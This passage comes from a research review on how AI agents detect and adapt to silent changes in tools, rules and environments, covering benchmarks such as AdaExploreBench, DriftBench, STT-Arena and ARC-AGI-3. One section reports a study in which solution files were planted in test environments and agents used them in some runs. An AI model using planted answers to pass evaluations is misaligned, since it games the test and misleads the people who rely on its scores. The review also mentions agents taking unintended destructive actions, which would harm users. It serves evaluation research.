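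An agent also rarely has to give up a belief in these games. Later levels combine rules it has already found with new ones, and the designers took care that it wouldn't start with strong expectations. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that an agent can quickly form beliefs about a strange environment and act on them, but much weaker evidence about how an agent responds when a tool it has used a thousand times behaves differently on the next call.

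## Changes that nobody announces

Versions 1.3 and 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server both accept a call that creates a code repository by giving only its name and leaving out the optional "private" field. Version 1.3 makes the repository public, so anyone can read it, while version 1.4 makes it private. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, confirmed this by running both versions with a recorder in place of the real service. Neither version returns an error, so an agent that was supposed to create a private repository but created a public one has no obvious reason to check the setting.

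GitHub (2026) did document this change, giving private as the default in its description of version 1.4. An agent that reads this can safely leave the field out as long as version 1.4 handles the call. But the version can change after the agent has written the call. If the call has to wait for a person's approval and administrators go back to version 1.3 in the meantime because of a fault, the approved call creates a public repository. Kim and Kang reproduced this with an ordinary rollback, and every waiting call created a public repository.

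In another of their experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a call to an invented tool, and an update changed the tool's default recipient while the call waited for permission. All 12 calls that waited through such an update used the new default. Paying closer attention wouldn't have helped the model, because it had already written the call. Stating its choice would have helped in the GitHub case, where a call that specified a private repository created one under either version.

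### Different behaviour behind the same description

Other updates change what a tool does without changing its description. Kim and Kang compared versions 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18 of a reference MCP server for Git, the version-control program. The older version wrongly treated a certain argument as a Git option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the call. They also tested DBHub, which connects agents to databases. In version 0.22.2, a call could change a database even in read-only mode, but version 0.22.6 refused the same call. The relevant descriptions were identical in both cases, so comparing them or requesting a new list of tools from the server would not reveal the change.

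In both cases the newer version is safer. An agent that relied on the old behaviour gets an error when it moves to the newer version, but an agent that moves back to the older version loses a protection it may be counting on without getting an error.

If an agent can't learn about a change by reading, it has to infer the change from results. It can wait for something to go wrong, or it can test now and then whether the tool still behaves as it did.

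### Decision rules that change midway

*AdaExploreBench*, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests whether agents do this. It has 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one episode, the agent plays a production planner and chooses among four actions for each order, from keeping the current sequence to rerouting the work elsewhere. Each order comes with eight numbers, but only three affect the best choice. The agent knows that the rule for the best choice might be a weighted sum, a list of conditions that must all hold, a list of conditions where any one is enough, or a checklist in order of priority. It doesn't know which kind of rule applies or which numbers matter.

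The cases arrive in 12 batches of eight. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 cases and see the reward for each possible action. After answering a batch, it sees the rewards for its choices, but the harness then removes the cases and the choices from its context. The results from its invented cases stay, so the agent has to learn the rule mostly from those.

After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one of the three, and one of the other two now has the opposite effect. In the planning episode, forecast machine downtime replaces expected repair time. Rising output on the production line, which used to favour milder action, now favours stronger action. The researchers chose the later cases so that the best action changed in about half of them.

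The main measure is calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit for choices that are nearly as good as the best one. For one order in the planning episode, the four actions pay 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. Rescaling these so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1 gives 0.57, 1, 0.02 and 0. A random choice would average 0.40. The benchmark averages the agent's rescaled results and the random ones over all cases, then calculates:

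calibrated accuracy = (agent's average − random average) / (1 − random average)

Random play therefore scores 0 on average and optimal play scores 100%. For this order alone, the formula gives 28% for keeping the current sequence and −66% for rerouting, which is what GPT-6 Sol chose.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
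| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 10.3 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 7.0 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 16.0 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 0.7 | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 0.1 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 1.0 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 0.2 | 6.3% |

Wang and colleagues didn't test the largest frontier models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best agents may do considerably better.

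The last column measures how well a model identified what had changed. Each change has three parts: one factor leaves, another enters and a third reverses. The score combines how many of these parts a model found with how many of its reported changes were correct, so it differs from the share of episodes in which the model found all three. That share was only 19.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17.6% for GPT-6 Sol. In 36.3% of episodes across all the models, the model described the rule in exactly the same way before and after the change.

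Reversals were especially hard to find. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 73.6% of the factors that left or entered but only 27.7% of the reversals. The scoring explains part of the gap, because a reversal counts only if the model had the direction right both before and after the change. In the planning episode, though, GPT-6 Sol had the right direction before the change. Afterward it tried two orders that differed only in the output trend, and the results favoured stronger action when output was rising, but it still reported the old direction at the end.

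### How much the change itself costs

Six of the eight models had clearly beaten random play before the change. Their accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the next batch, and in the last two batches all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

The researchers also ran episodes without a change to see how much of the overall difficulty came from it. Accuracy in these episodes was higher by an average of 6.2 points across six models, or 5.3 points with Qwen3.5-9B included. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no such runs. The difference varied widely by model. For example, it was 14.7 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.6 for GPT-6 Sol.

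Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-6 Sol was already close to the best it could do without a change. But the model made 57 probes per episode when the rule stayed the same and 99 when it changed, so it may have kept its overall score up by investigating more. That would be a form of adaptation that the accuracy figures don't show.

Keeping the completed cases in context made a bigger difference, raising accuracy by 9.4 points over the six models and by 10.3 over all seven, even though the rule still changed. The researchers conclude that agents are better at using evidence than at collecting it. However, the extra evidence didn't help models describe the change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 17.5 points of accuracy, but its recognition score slipped from 44.5% to 43.7%. Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.9 points of accuracy and almost stopped repeating old probes, so it may have relied on cases from before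 the change that no longer applied.

Making agents probe before every batch didn't help either. Across the seven models, the average number of probes rose from 43 to 63, while accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. The choice of probes evidently matters more than the number.

### Missed changes and false alarms

Results in AdaExploreBench are deterministic, as in AlienCode, so an agent can determine whether the rule has changed by repeating a suitable old probe. But real tools sometimes fail for reasons other than a change. An agent that suspects a change after every failure will raise many false alarms, while one that waits for more evidence will take longer to notice a real change.

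Suppose a tool normally fails at random on 5% of calls, and after a silent change it fails at random on half of them. The agent suspects a change after k failures in a row. The average wait for such a run is 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ calls, where p is the chance of failure on each call.

| Failures in a row | Calls to detect a real change | Calls between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 420 |
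| 3 | 14 | 8,420 |

Waiting for a second failure takes four more calls and removes about 95% of the false alarms. The extra calls are worth making if they look up train times, but not if each one might delete a customer's records. An agent can often avoid the choice by responding to the first failure with a harmless test.

AdaExploreBench can't show how agents handle this trade-off. In the runs without a change, the researchers asked each model to describe the rule only once, at the end, so they couldn't measure how often a model wrongly reported a change.

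In most DriftBench cases, by contrast, the right response is to do nothing. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built the benchmark from agent skills, which are written procedures that agents store and reuse, for example to deploy a web service. A skill goes stale when something it depends on changes, such as a web address or the version of a software package. Of the benchmark's 880 pairs, 281 contain a change that matters. A language model proposed 174 of these changes, and the other 107 came from real software records. Nothing changed in 49 of the remaining pairs, only the formatting changed in 300, and a value changed harmlessly in 250, such as a version number in a comment.

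The researchers compared several monitors, including their own, SkillGuard. SkillGuard uses a language model to identify the details a skill depends on, then checks only those.

| Monitor | Changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Check every address, version and setting mentioned | 30% | 40% |
| Scan for outdated software packages | 11% | 10% |
| Extract the skill's requirements in one pass | 45% | 0% |
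| SkillGuard with its best model, Qwen3.6-Plus | 76% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with its weakest model, Qwen3-235B | 24% | 0% |

False alarms matter even more when real changes are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 stored skills and 50 of them are stale. Checking every value would catch 15 stale skills and raise 380 false alarms. Only about 4% of the warnings would be real, so people would soon stop reading them.

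SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 harmless pairs, but its main test of detection was relatively easy because it was given a description of each change and had to work out whether the skill depended on the old value. When it had to find changes itself among 49 real skills, it caught 12 of the 22 stale ones and flagged 2 of the 27 thought to be fresh. Fan and colleagues later judged those two to be stale as well, which left no false alarms among 25 fresh skills. A sample that small is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 11%.

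DriftBench also tests programs that read documents, not agents at work. Such a program could miss a change like DBHub's, which leaves no outdated value in a skill. Running each skill would be more thorough. In a simulated comparison, this caught every change without false alarms, but the simulation assumed a complete working environment.

Software that guards an agent's calls faces the same trade-off. Kim and Kang tested six calls that were waiting during a version change. Under the new version, three would still create private repositories, but the other three would create public ones. Blocking every call after the version change stopped all six, while approving every call let through the three public ones. Their system works out what each call would do under the new version. It completed the three safe calls and blocked the others.

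### Tools that stop working

In AdaExploreBench, agents can investigate before they commit to anything. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026), agents must notice a change in the middle of routine work. The test adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that the examiner changes without warning.

Ye's agents look up free times for meetings. They have three groups of five tools that should all do the same job, but only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return a failure message with no details. The working group changes after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session, while the tools' descriptions stay the same. Ye copied each session at turn 40 and continued it in three ways. In one copy nothing changed, in another the first group started working again, and in the last the third group worked for the first time. The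 table shows how often agents completed a turn's task over the next 25 turns, averaged over 16 sessions per model.

| Model | No change | Back to the first group | On to the third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when the third group began to work. Any agent that had tried this group earlier had seen it fail every time, so distrusting it was reasonable at first but became unreasonable as the other groups kept failing.

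GPT-5.5 could have reached its high completion rate without noticing the change. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls a working tool at any point, and GPT-5.5 called all three groups in about half of the turns after the third group came into use. Only a quarter of its calls went to the group that worked. Calling all three is a sensible way to look up free times, since an extra call does little harm, but an agent that did the same with payment services might pay a bill three times.

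Ye then added an instruction to keep using the tool that worked last and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each model by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. So GPT-5.5 could follow the working tool but didn't do so by default. The instruction suits this test because a tool here either always works or always fails. If a good tool failed at random on 5% of calls, the instruction would make an agent abandon it about once every 20 calls.

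### Events that spoil a plan

Sometimes the tools keep working but the facts behind a plan change. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which an event upsets the plan partway through. In one task, an agent has to send insulin to a clinic, but after the delivery vehicle leaves, an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours. The agent can discover the change by looking up the hours. It then has to cancel the first delivery and arrange a faster one.

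Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, at 35.4%, and GPT-5.4 completed 34.5%. These results date from May 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 41.8% of the easy tasks and 23.7% of the hard ones. Another 30 tasks become impossible after the event, and the agent passes if it recognises this and tells the user. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52.2% of these and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 63.3%, but an agent that gives up easily would also do well on them.

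Many of the tasks would be difficult even without the events, so Hui and colleagues retested four models with the events removed. All four did better, so the events account for some of the failures. The models' ranking also changed, which means the best agent in a stable environment isn't necessarily the best in a changing one.

Agents that failed often repeated the same call with similar inputs and never looked up the current state. Others noticed a problem but misread it, for instance by treating a new regulation as a technical fault. Agents also often made a correction and stopped without checking that it was enough.

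### Harm done before anyone notices

None of these tests separately measures the harm an agent does between a change and the moment it notices. AdaExploreBench comes closest, because wrong choices lose the agent points and the scores for each batch show how much it loses after the change. But the losses are small by design. The best possible choice earns 1 point and the worst loses a third of a point, so no single mistake can outweigh a run of good decisions, whereas deleting a company's database would.

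In Ye's test, the harness blocks tools that would send a message or change a calendar unless the user has asked for that. If the agent tries to use a blocked tool, the turn counts as incomplete, just as it does after a failed lookup. STT-Arena checks the state of the environment after the agent finishes, so harm that the agent repairs along the way doesn't affect the score. DriftBench involves no actions.

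*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) reports a score that includes damage. The agents collect keys and look for a door on a grid while hazards spread and movement becomes less reliable. On the largest grid, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 26% of 50 games and GPT-5 mini in 30%, but their average scores were −28.3 and −2.2. Agents with similar success rates can evidently incur very different penalties.

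Those averages cover only successful games, so they leave out any damage in games that agents lost. The score also doesn't separate penalties that follow an unnoticed change from other penalties. Agents also learn from a log when the environment shifts.

Testers could measure this harm directly by recording when the change happens and counting every action that alters something from then until the agent checks or corrects its assumption. In the GitHub case, an agent might wrongly believe that a repository it has created is private. An agent that checks the setting straight away exposes nothing, but if another uploads a company's code first and checks an hour later, anyone could have copied the code in the meantime. Both agents would end up with the code in a private repository, so a test based only on the final state would give them the same score.

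## Evidence that agents see but do not use

Some agents fail because they never check for the information they need, such as whether a new repository is private or public. Others have the decisive information on the screen but don't use it. Success rates alone can't distinguish these failures, so a tester has to place useful information where the agent could find it, then record separately whether the agent saw it and whether it used it.

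### Solutions left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks, and in SWE-bench Verified, the solution was a file named solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps to do everyday jobs such as managing email, the researchers added a command to the help text, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

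The models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. Each model attempted every task ten times. The table shows how often the solution appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent then used it.

| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
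| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A Reasoning | 79.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Command A Reasoning | 93.9% | 14.8% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A Reasoning | 90.8% | 6.3% |

Any command that named the solution counted as using it, even if the agent only opened the file and then ignored it, so the reported rates can overstate use. The Terminal-Bench prompt also told agents to investigate every file they found before starting work, so an agent that saw the file but didn't open it was disobeying an instruction. With a plainer prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in only 23.1% of runs.

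gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5% of tasks on the original Terminal-Bench, 55.9% when the folder contained the solution, and 81.7% when the prompt also told it to find the solution file and run it. Adding the file without the instruction therefore produced about 31% of the gain from adding both. The model's success rate rose by 2.6 percentage points in AppWorld and by one point on SWE-bench.

When the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, its use of the solution rose from 11.1% to 37.1% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-bench, but stayed near zero on AppWorld.

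Extra tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-bench, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file-editing tool. They ran the comparison in two harnesses, Terminus and SWE-agent, and the solution was present throughout. The Command A Reasoning model they used here was a version trained on software tasks.

| Model and harness | Used the solution, without editor | Used it, with editor | Task success, without editor | Task success, with editor |
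|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4% | 11.3% | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 48.6% |
| Command A Reasoning, Terminus | 21.5% | 19.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Command A Reasoning, SWE-agent | 11.1% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 35.2% |

The researchers suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing out of habit instead of looking around first. They also say that restricting agents to the command line roughly doubles their use of the solution, but this is true only in SWE-agent. They conclude that agents perform best on the original benchmarks in the setups that make them most curious. The results for prompts support this, since the instruction to investigate every file raised gpt-oss-120b's success on the original Terminal-Bench from 40.0% to 44.5%, but the editor made agents less curious and more successful.

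The effect of training data depended on the benchmark. On AppWorld, a copy of Command A Reasoning trained on AppWorld tasks used the solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for a copy trained on the broader Terminal-Bench-style tasks. On SWE-bench, the copy trained on software tasks used the solution in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the Terminal-Bench copy. Each copy learned from general examples of tool use and from gpt-oss-120b's shortest successful run on each benchmark-style task. Keeping only the shortest runs probably taught the copies to avoid detours, including useful ones. Three attempts to train agents to take more notice of their surroundings failed.

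Noticing something can also lower an agent's performance. When the researchers encrypted the solution and left a guide to decrypting it, gpt-oss-120b completed only 37.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks, fewer than with no solution. Some agents presumably spent their effort on the decryption.

### Ignoring or declining

A student who finds the answer key on a teacher's desk may decide not to read it. If the agents were likewise choosing not to use the file, their low rates of use would be a sign of honesty, and the agents that ran it would be the worrying ones.

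Engländer and colleagues also checked whether agents left the solution unused because they suspected a trap. For the runs in which an agent saw the solution but didn't use it, they had GLM-4.7 read the agent's reasoning for three turns after each sighting and sort the runs into five groups. It put none in the group for suspected traps. With gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution in 50.0% of these runs, mentioned it without planning to look at it in 44.6%, and expressed a preference for solving the task independently in 4.9%. On SWE-bench, the agent never mentioned the solution in over 96% of both models' runs.

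None of the five groups was specifically for runs in which the agent decided that using the file would be cheating. Such a run would fit best among the preferences for independent work, which never exceeded 4.9%, but GLM-4.7 might have classified it as a bare mention. The one bare mention printed in the paper looks like inattention. In it, gpt-oss-120b goes through the list of available apps, with "solution" between "simple_note" and "splitwise", and moves on to the phone app. An agent's silence is harder to interpret, because a model could have learned in training to leave answer keys alone without stating a reason.

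Other results count against the cheating explanation. If the agent avoided solution.sh because using it seemed like cheating, it should be more willing to use a file called README.md, but gpt-oss-120b used the two at almost the same rate (37.1% and 37.5%). In another condition, the researchers asked the agent, after the solution appeared, whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Use rose to 53.3%, although the question didn't give permission to use the solution. A reminder is more likely to help an agent that has overlooked something than one that has refused it, though the agent may have taken the question as a hint.

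The study therefore doesn't rule out that some agents declined on principle, though this is unlikely to be the main reason. A better test would plant something useful that doesn't look like an answer, such as a note that a tool's default setting has changed. It would also need newer models, because the study appeared in April 2026 but included none of the leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

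### New games taken for old ones

Unlike a planted solution, the screen in an ARC-AGI-3 game needs interpretation, so an agent can watch it closely and still misunderstand it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The analysts wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

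Most often, the models saw what an action did but did not work out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and it saw the paint pour two steps later. It never connected the two observations and scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks. In their traces, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 referred to Tetris, Frogger, Pong, Sokoban and several other games. A slight visual resemblance could lead a model to assume that a new game worked like a familiar one, and it then wasted moves on tests that made sense only in the familiar game.

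The third error was winning a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 kept this assumption, concluded that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it confidently, whereas GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but not commit to it. In ar25, which depends on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In terms of the Bayesian example at the start, Opus 4.7 gave too much weight to its first few observations and GPT-5.5 gave too little.

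This evidence is limited because ARC Prize doesn't report how many runs contained each error. GPT-5.5's ordinary runs also didn't include its reasoning, so the analysts used a separate mode that prompted it to describe how it understood the game. That prompt may have led the model to name familiar games more often than it relied on them.

The official harness may also have contributed. It deletes private reasoning, which could explain why GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. With the memory settings that OpenAI tried in July, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Losing private reasoning doesn't explain why agents left planted solutions unused, however. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 35.8% of runs when the harness kept its reasoning and 40.4% when it didn't.

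Later models make these errors less often, or recover from them. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5%. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it interpreted the games as systems of objects and passed early levels, but then pursued a wrong sub-goal. In July, Claude Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder reports that it played four of them at or above human level. By September, GPT-6 Astra was finishing nearly every hidden game when it could use its own memory features. It could not finish the later levels of a game while still mistaking it for Breakout, so it must either avoid such mistakes or correct them within a few moves.

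The evidence on other models is less clear. ARC Prize lists Grok 4.7 at 10.1% in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% in October, scores low enough that both may still make the old errors. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra describes its notes and efficiency but doesn't count those errors, so it can't be compared directly with the May traces.

### Exploring before the work begins

If agents overlook what they see during a task, one remedy is to let them explore the environment beforehand. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map.

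For each site, GPT-4o invents ten personas, each with something to find out, such as a first-time visitor who wonders what happens if they search for a flight without choosing a date. An agent running on GPT-4.1 acts out each persona for up to 30 steps, with instructions to try new things. After each step, a model compares the page before and after and writes a short rule, such as "clicking Go opens a calendar". Another model, o3, deletes obvious and repeated rules, and the rest go into the agent's prompt for every later task on the site.

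On the 48 tasks that involve more than one site, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 2% to 23%, or from about 1 task to 11. Results on single sites were mixed.

| WebArena tasks | Number of tasks | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 after exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 48% | 45% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 31% | 27% |
| Shopping | 187 | 37% | 33% |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% |
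| Multi-site | 48 | 2% | 23% |

The paper reports that GPT-4.1's overall success rate rose from 30% to 35% after exploring, but the larger categories got worse. Weighted by the number of tasks in each row, the rate barely changed, from 33.8% to 34.6%. The 2% on multi-site tasks is also suspiciously low, since GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, completed 12% of them both before and after exploring.

Exploring did help GPT-4o mini elsewhere, improving its results on all five single sites and raising its overall success rate from 12% to 18%. It did just as well when it explored for itself as when GPT-4.1 explored for it. Chen and colleagues suggest that rules add little on sites whose behavior a model already predicts correctly, and that the longer prompt may hurt performance there. GPT-4.1 presumably predicted more of these sites' behavior correctly than GPT-4o mini did.

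Exploring a site takes up to 300 actions and about 7 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Spread over all 812 tasks, exploration adds fewer than two actions per task. For a site that an agent visits only once, it could take ten times as many actions as the benchmark allows in one run.

The rules can also go out of date, because each one comes from a single observed step and the agent doesn't revise it later. If the shop's owner redesigns the site, the prompt will describe pages that no longer exist, and the agent will have wrong expectations from its rules instead of from its training.

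### Rules that must earn their authority

*EvoBelief* is designed for environments that may change. Before acting, the system predicts the result, and if the prediction is wrong, it writes down one or more hypotheses of the form "under these conditions, this action has this effect". The failed prediction that prompted a hypothesis isn't enough to establish it. In most of the tests, a hypothesis can guide the agent only after at least two episodes involving different objects support it. Counterexamples then narrow the hypothesis or remove it.

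In one household simulation, the system formed a rule from an episode with bread that an agent must be holding an object and standing at the open fridge to cool it there. An episode with lettuce confirmed the rule. Three tasks later, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 was across the kitchen from the fridge with a mug to cool. Using the rule, it walked to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. A control agent with the same model but no learned rules tried to cool the mug from where it stood, got the message "Nothing happens" and did not recover within its 50 decisions.

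A harder test uses a grid with two rooms, a locked door and three coloured keys. The agent has 24 steps to reach a box in the far room and lift it. The key that matches the door never works. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, with no warning of the switch. Two versions each add another hidden rule. In one, the agent can lift the box only when the door is shut and its hands are empty. In the other, the key unlocks the door but doesn't open it, and the agent has to try the door again with empty hands.

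| Version | Control, before and after the switch | EvoBelief, before and after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Key switch only | 48.3%, 50.0% | 83.3%, 78.3% |
| Box needs a shut door | 0%, 0% | 61.7%, 95.0% |
| Door needs a second try | 1.7%, 0% | 78.3%, 81.7% |

In one sequence of episodes, the system withdrew its old rule about the blue key after the rule failed at the first attempt in episodes 21 and 22. The agent was succeeding again by episode 24, through experiments and its ordinary guesses, and an experiment in episode 26 confirmed the new rule about the green key.

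The researchers had designed the two harder versions to contradict the model's expectations and had used some of the layouts while building the system, so they also tested it on new layouts of those versions. It succeeded in 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the control. When they also swapped the names of all the colours and rooms, the system succeeded in 80.8% and the control in 7.1%, so the learned rules evidently didn't depend on particular names. However, the system relied on code written for this environment to turn each observation into a form it could test, and an agent in an unfamiliar office system wouldn't have that code.

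Requiring independent confirmation of a rule made no clear difference. A version that acted on a rule after a single supporting case succeeded in 68.3% of episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same layouts. The paper reports this as a null result and notes that the environment is deterministic, so one observation is usually enough. If one result in 20 were a fluke, a single case would mislead the agent 5% of the time and two independent cases 0.25% of the time, but nobody has yet tested the system under such conditions. Removing either the experiments or the learned rules, by contrast, cut success from 79.2% to 0.4%.

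The experiments on the grid took 1,051 actions over 240 episodes, about 4.4 of the 24 steps allowed in each. The system still made fewer model calls than the control (98 per episode against 178) because it finished sooner. In a simulated science laboratory, the researchers let it use up to 208 of its 320 actions for experiments.

The number of actions is a poor measure of the burden of exploration when a probe can do damage. Chen and colleagues instruct their explorer to try new things, which is harmless on a copy of a shop but could place real orders on a live one. The confirmation requirement in *EvoBelief* creates a different problem, because it applies to warnings as well as permissions. Suppose an agent learns that a command erases a company's live database. Taken literally, the requirement would stop that lesson from blocking the command until a second case confirmed it. A safer system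 would require more evidence to allow a dangerous action than to forbid one. The paper proposes explicit risk limits or human approval for costly or irreversible experiments, but doesn't test either.

Probing a copy avoids the damage only if the copy is really separate, as the PocketOS agent wrongly assumed of its staging environment.
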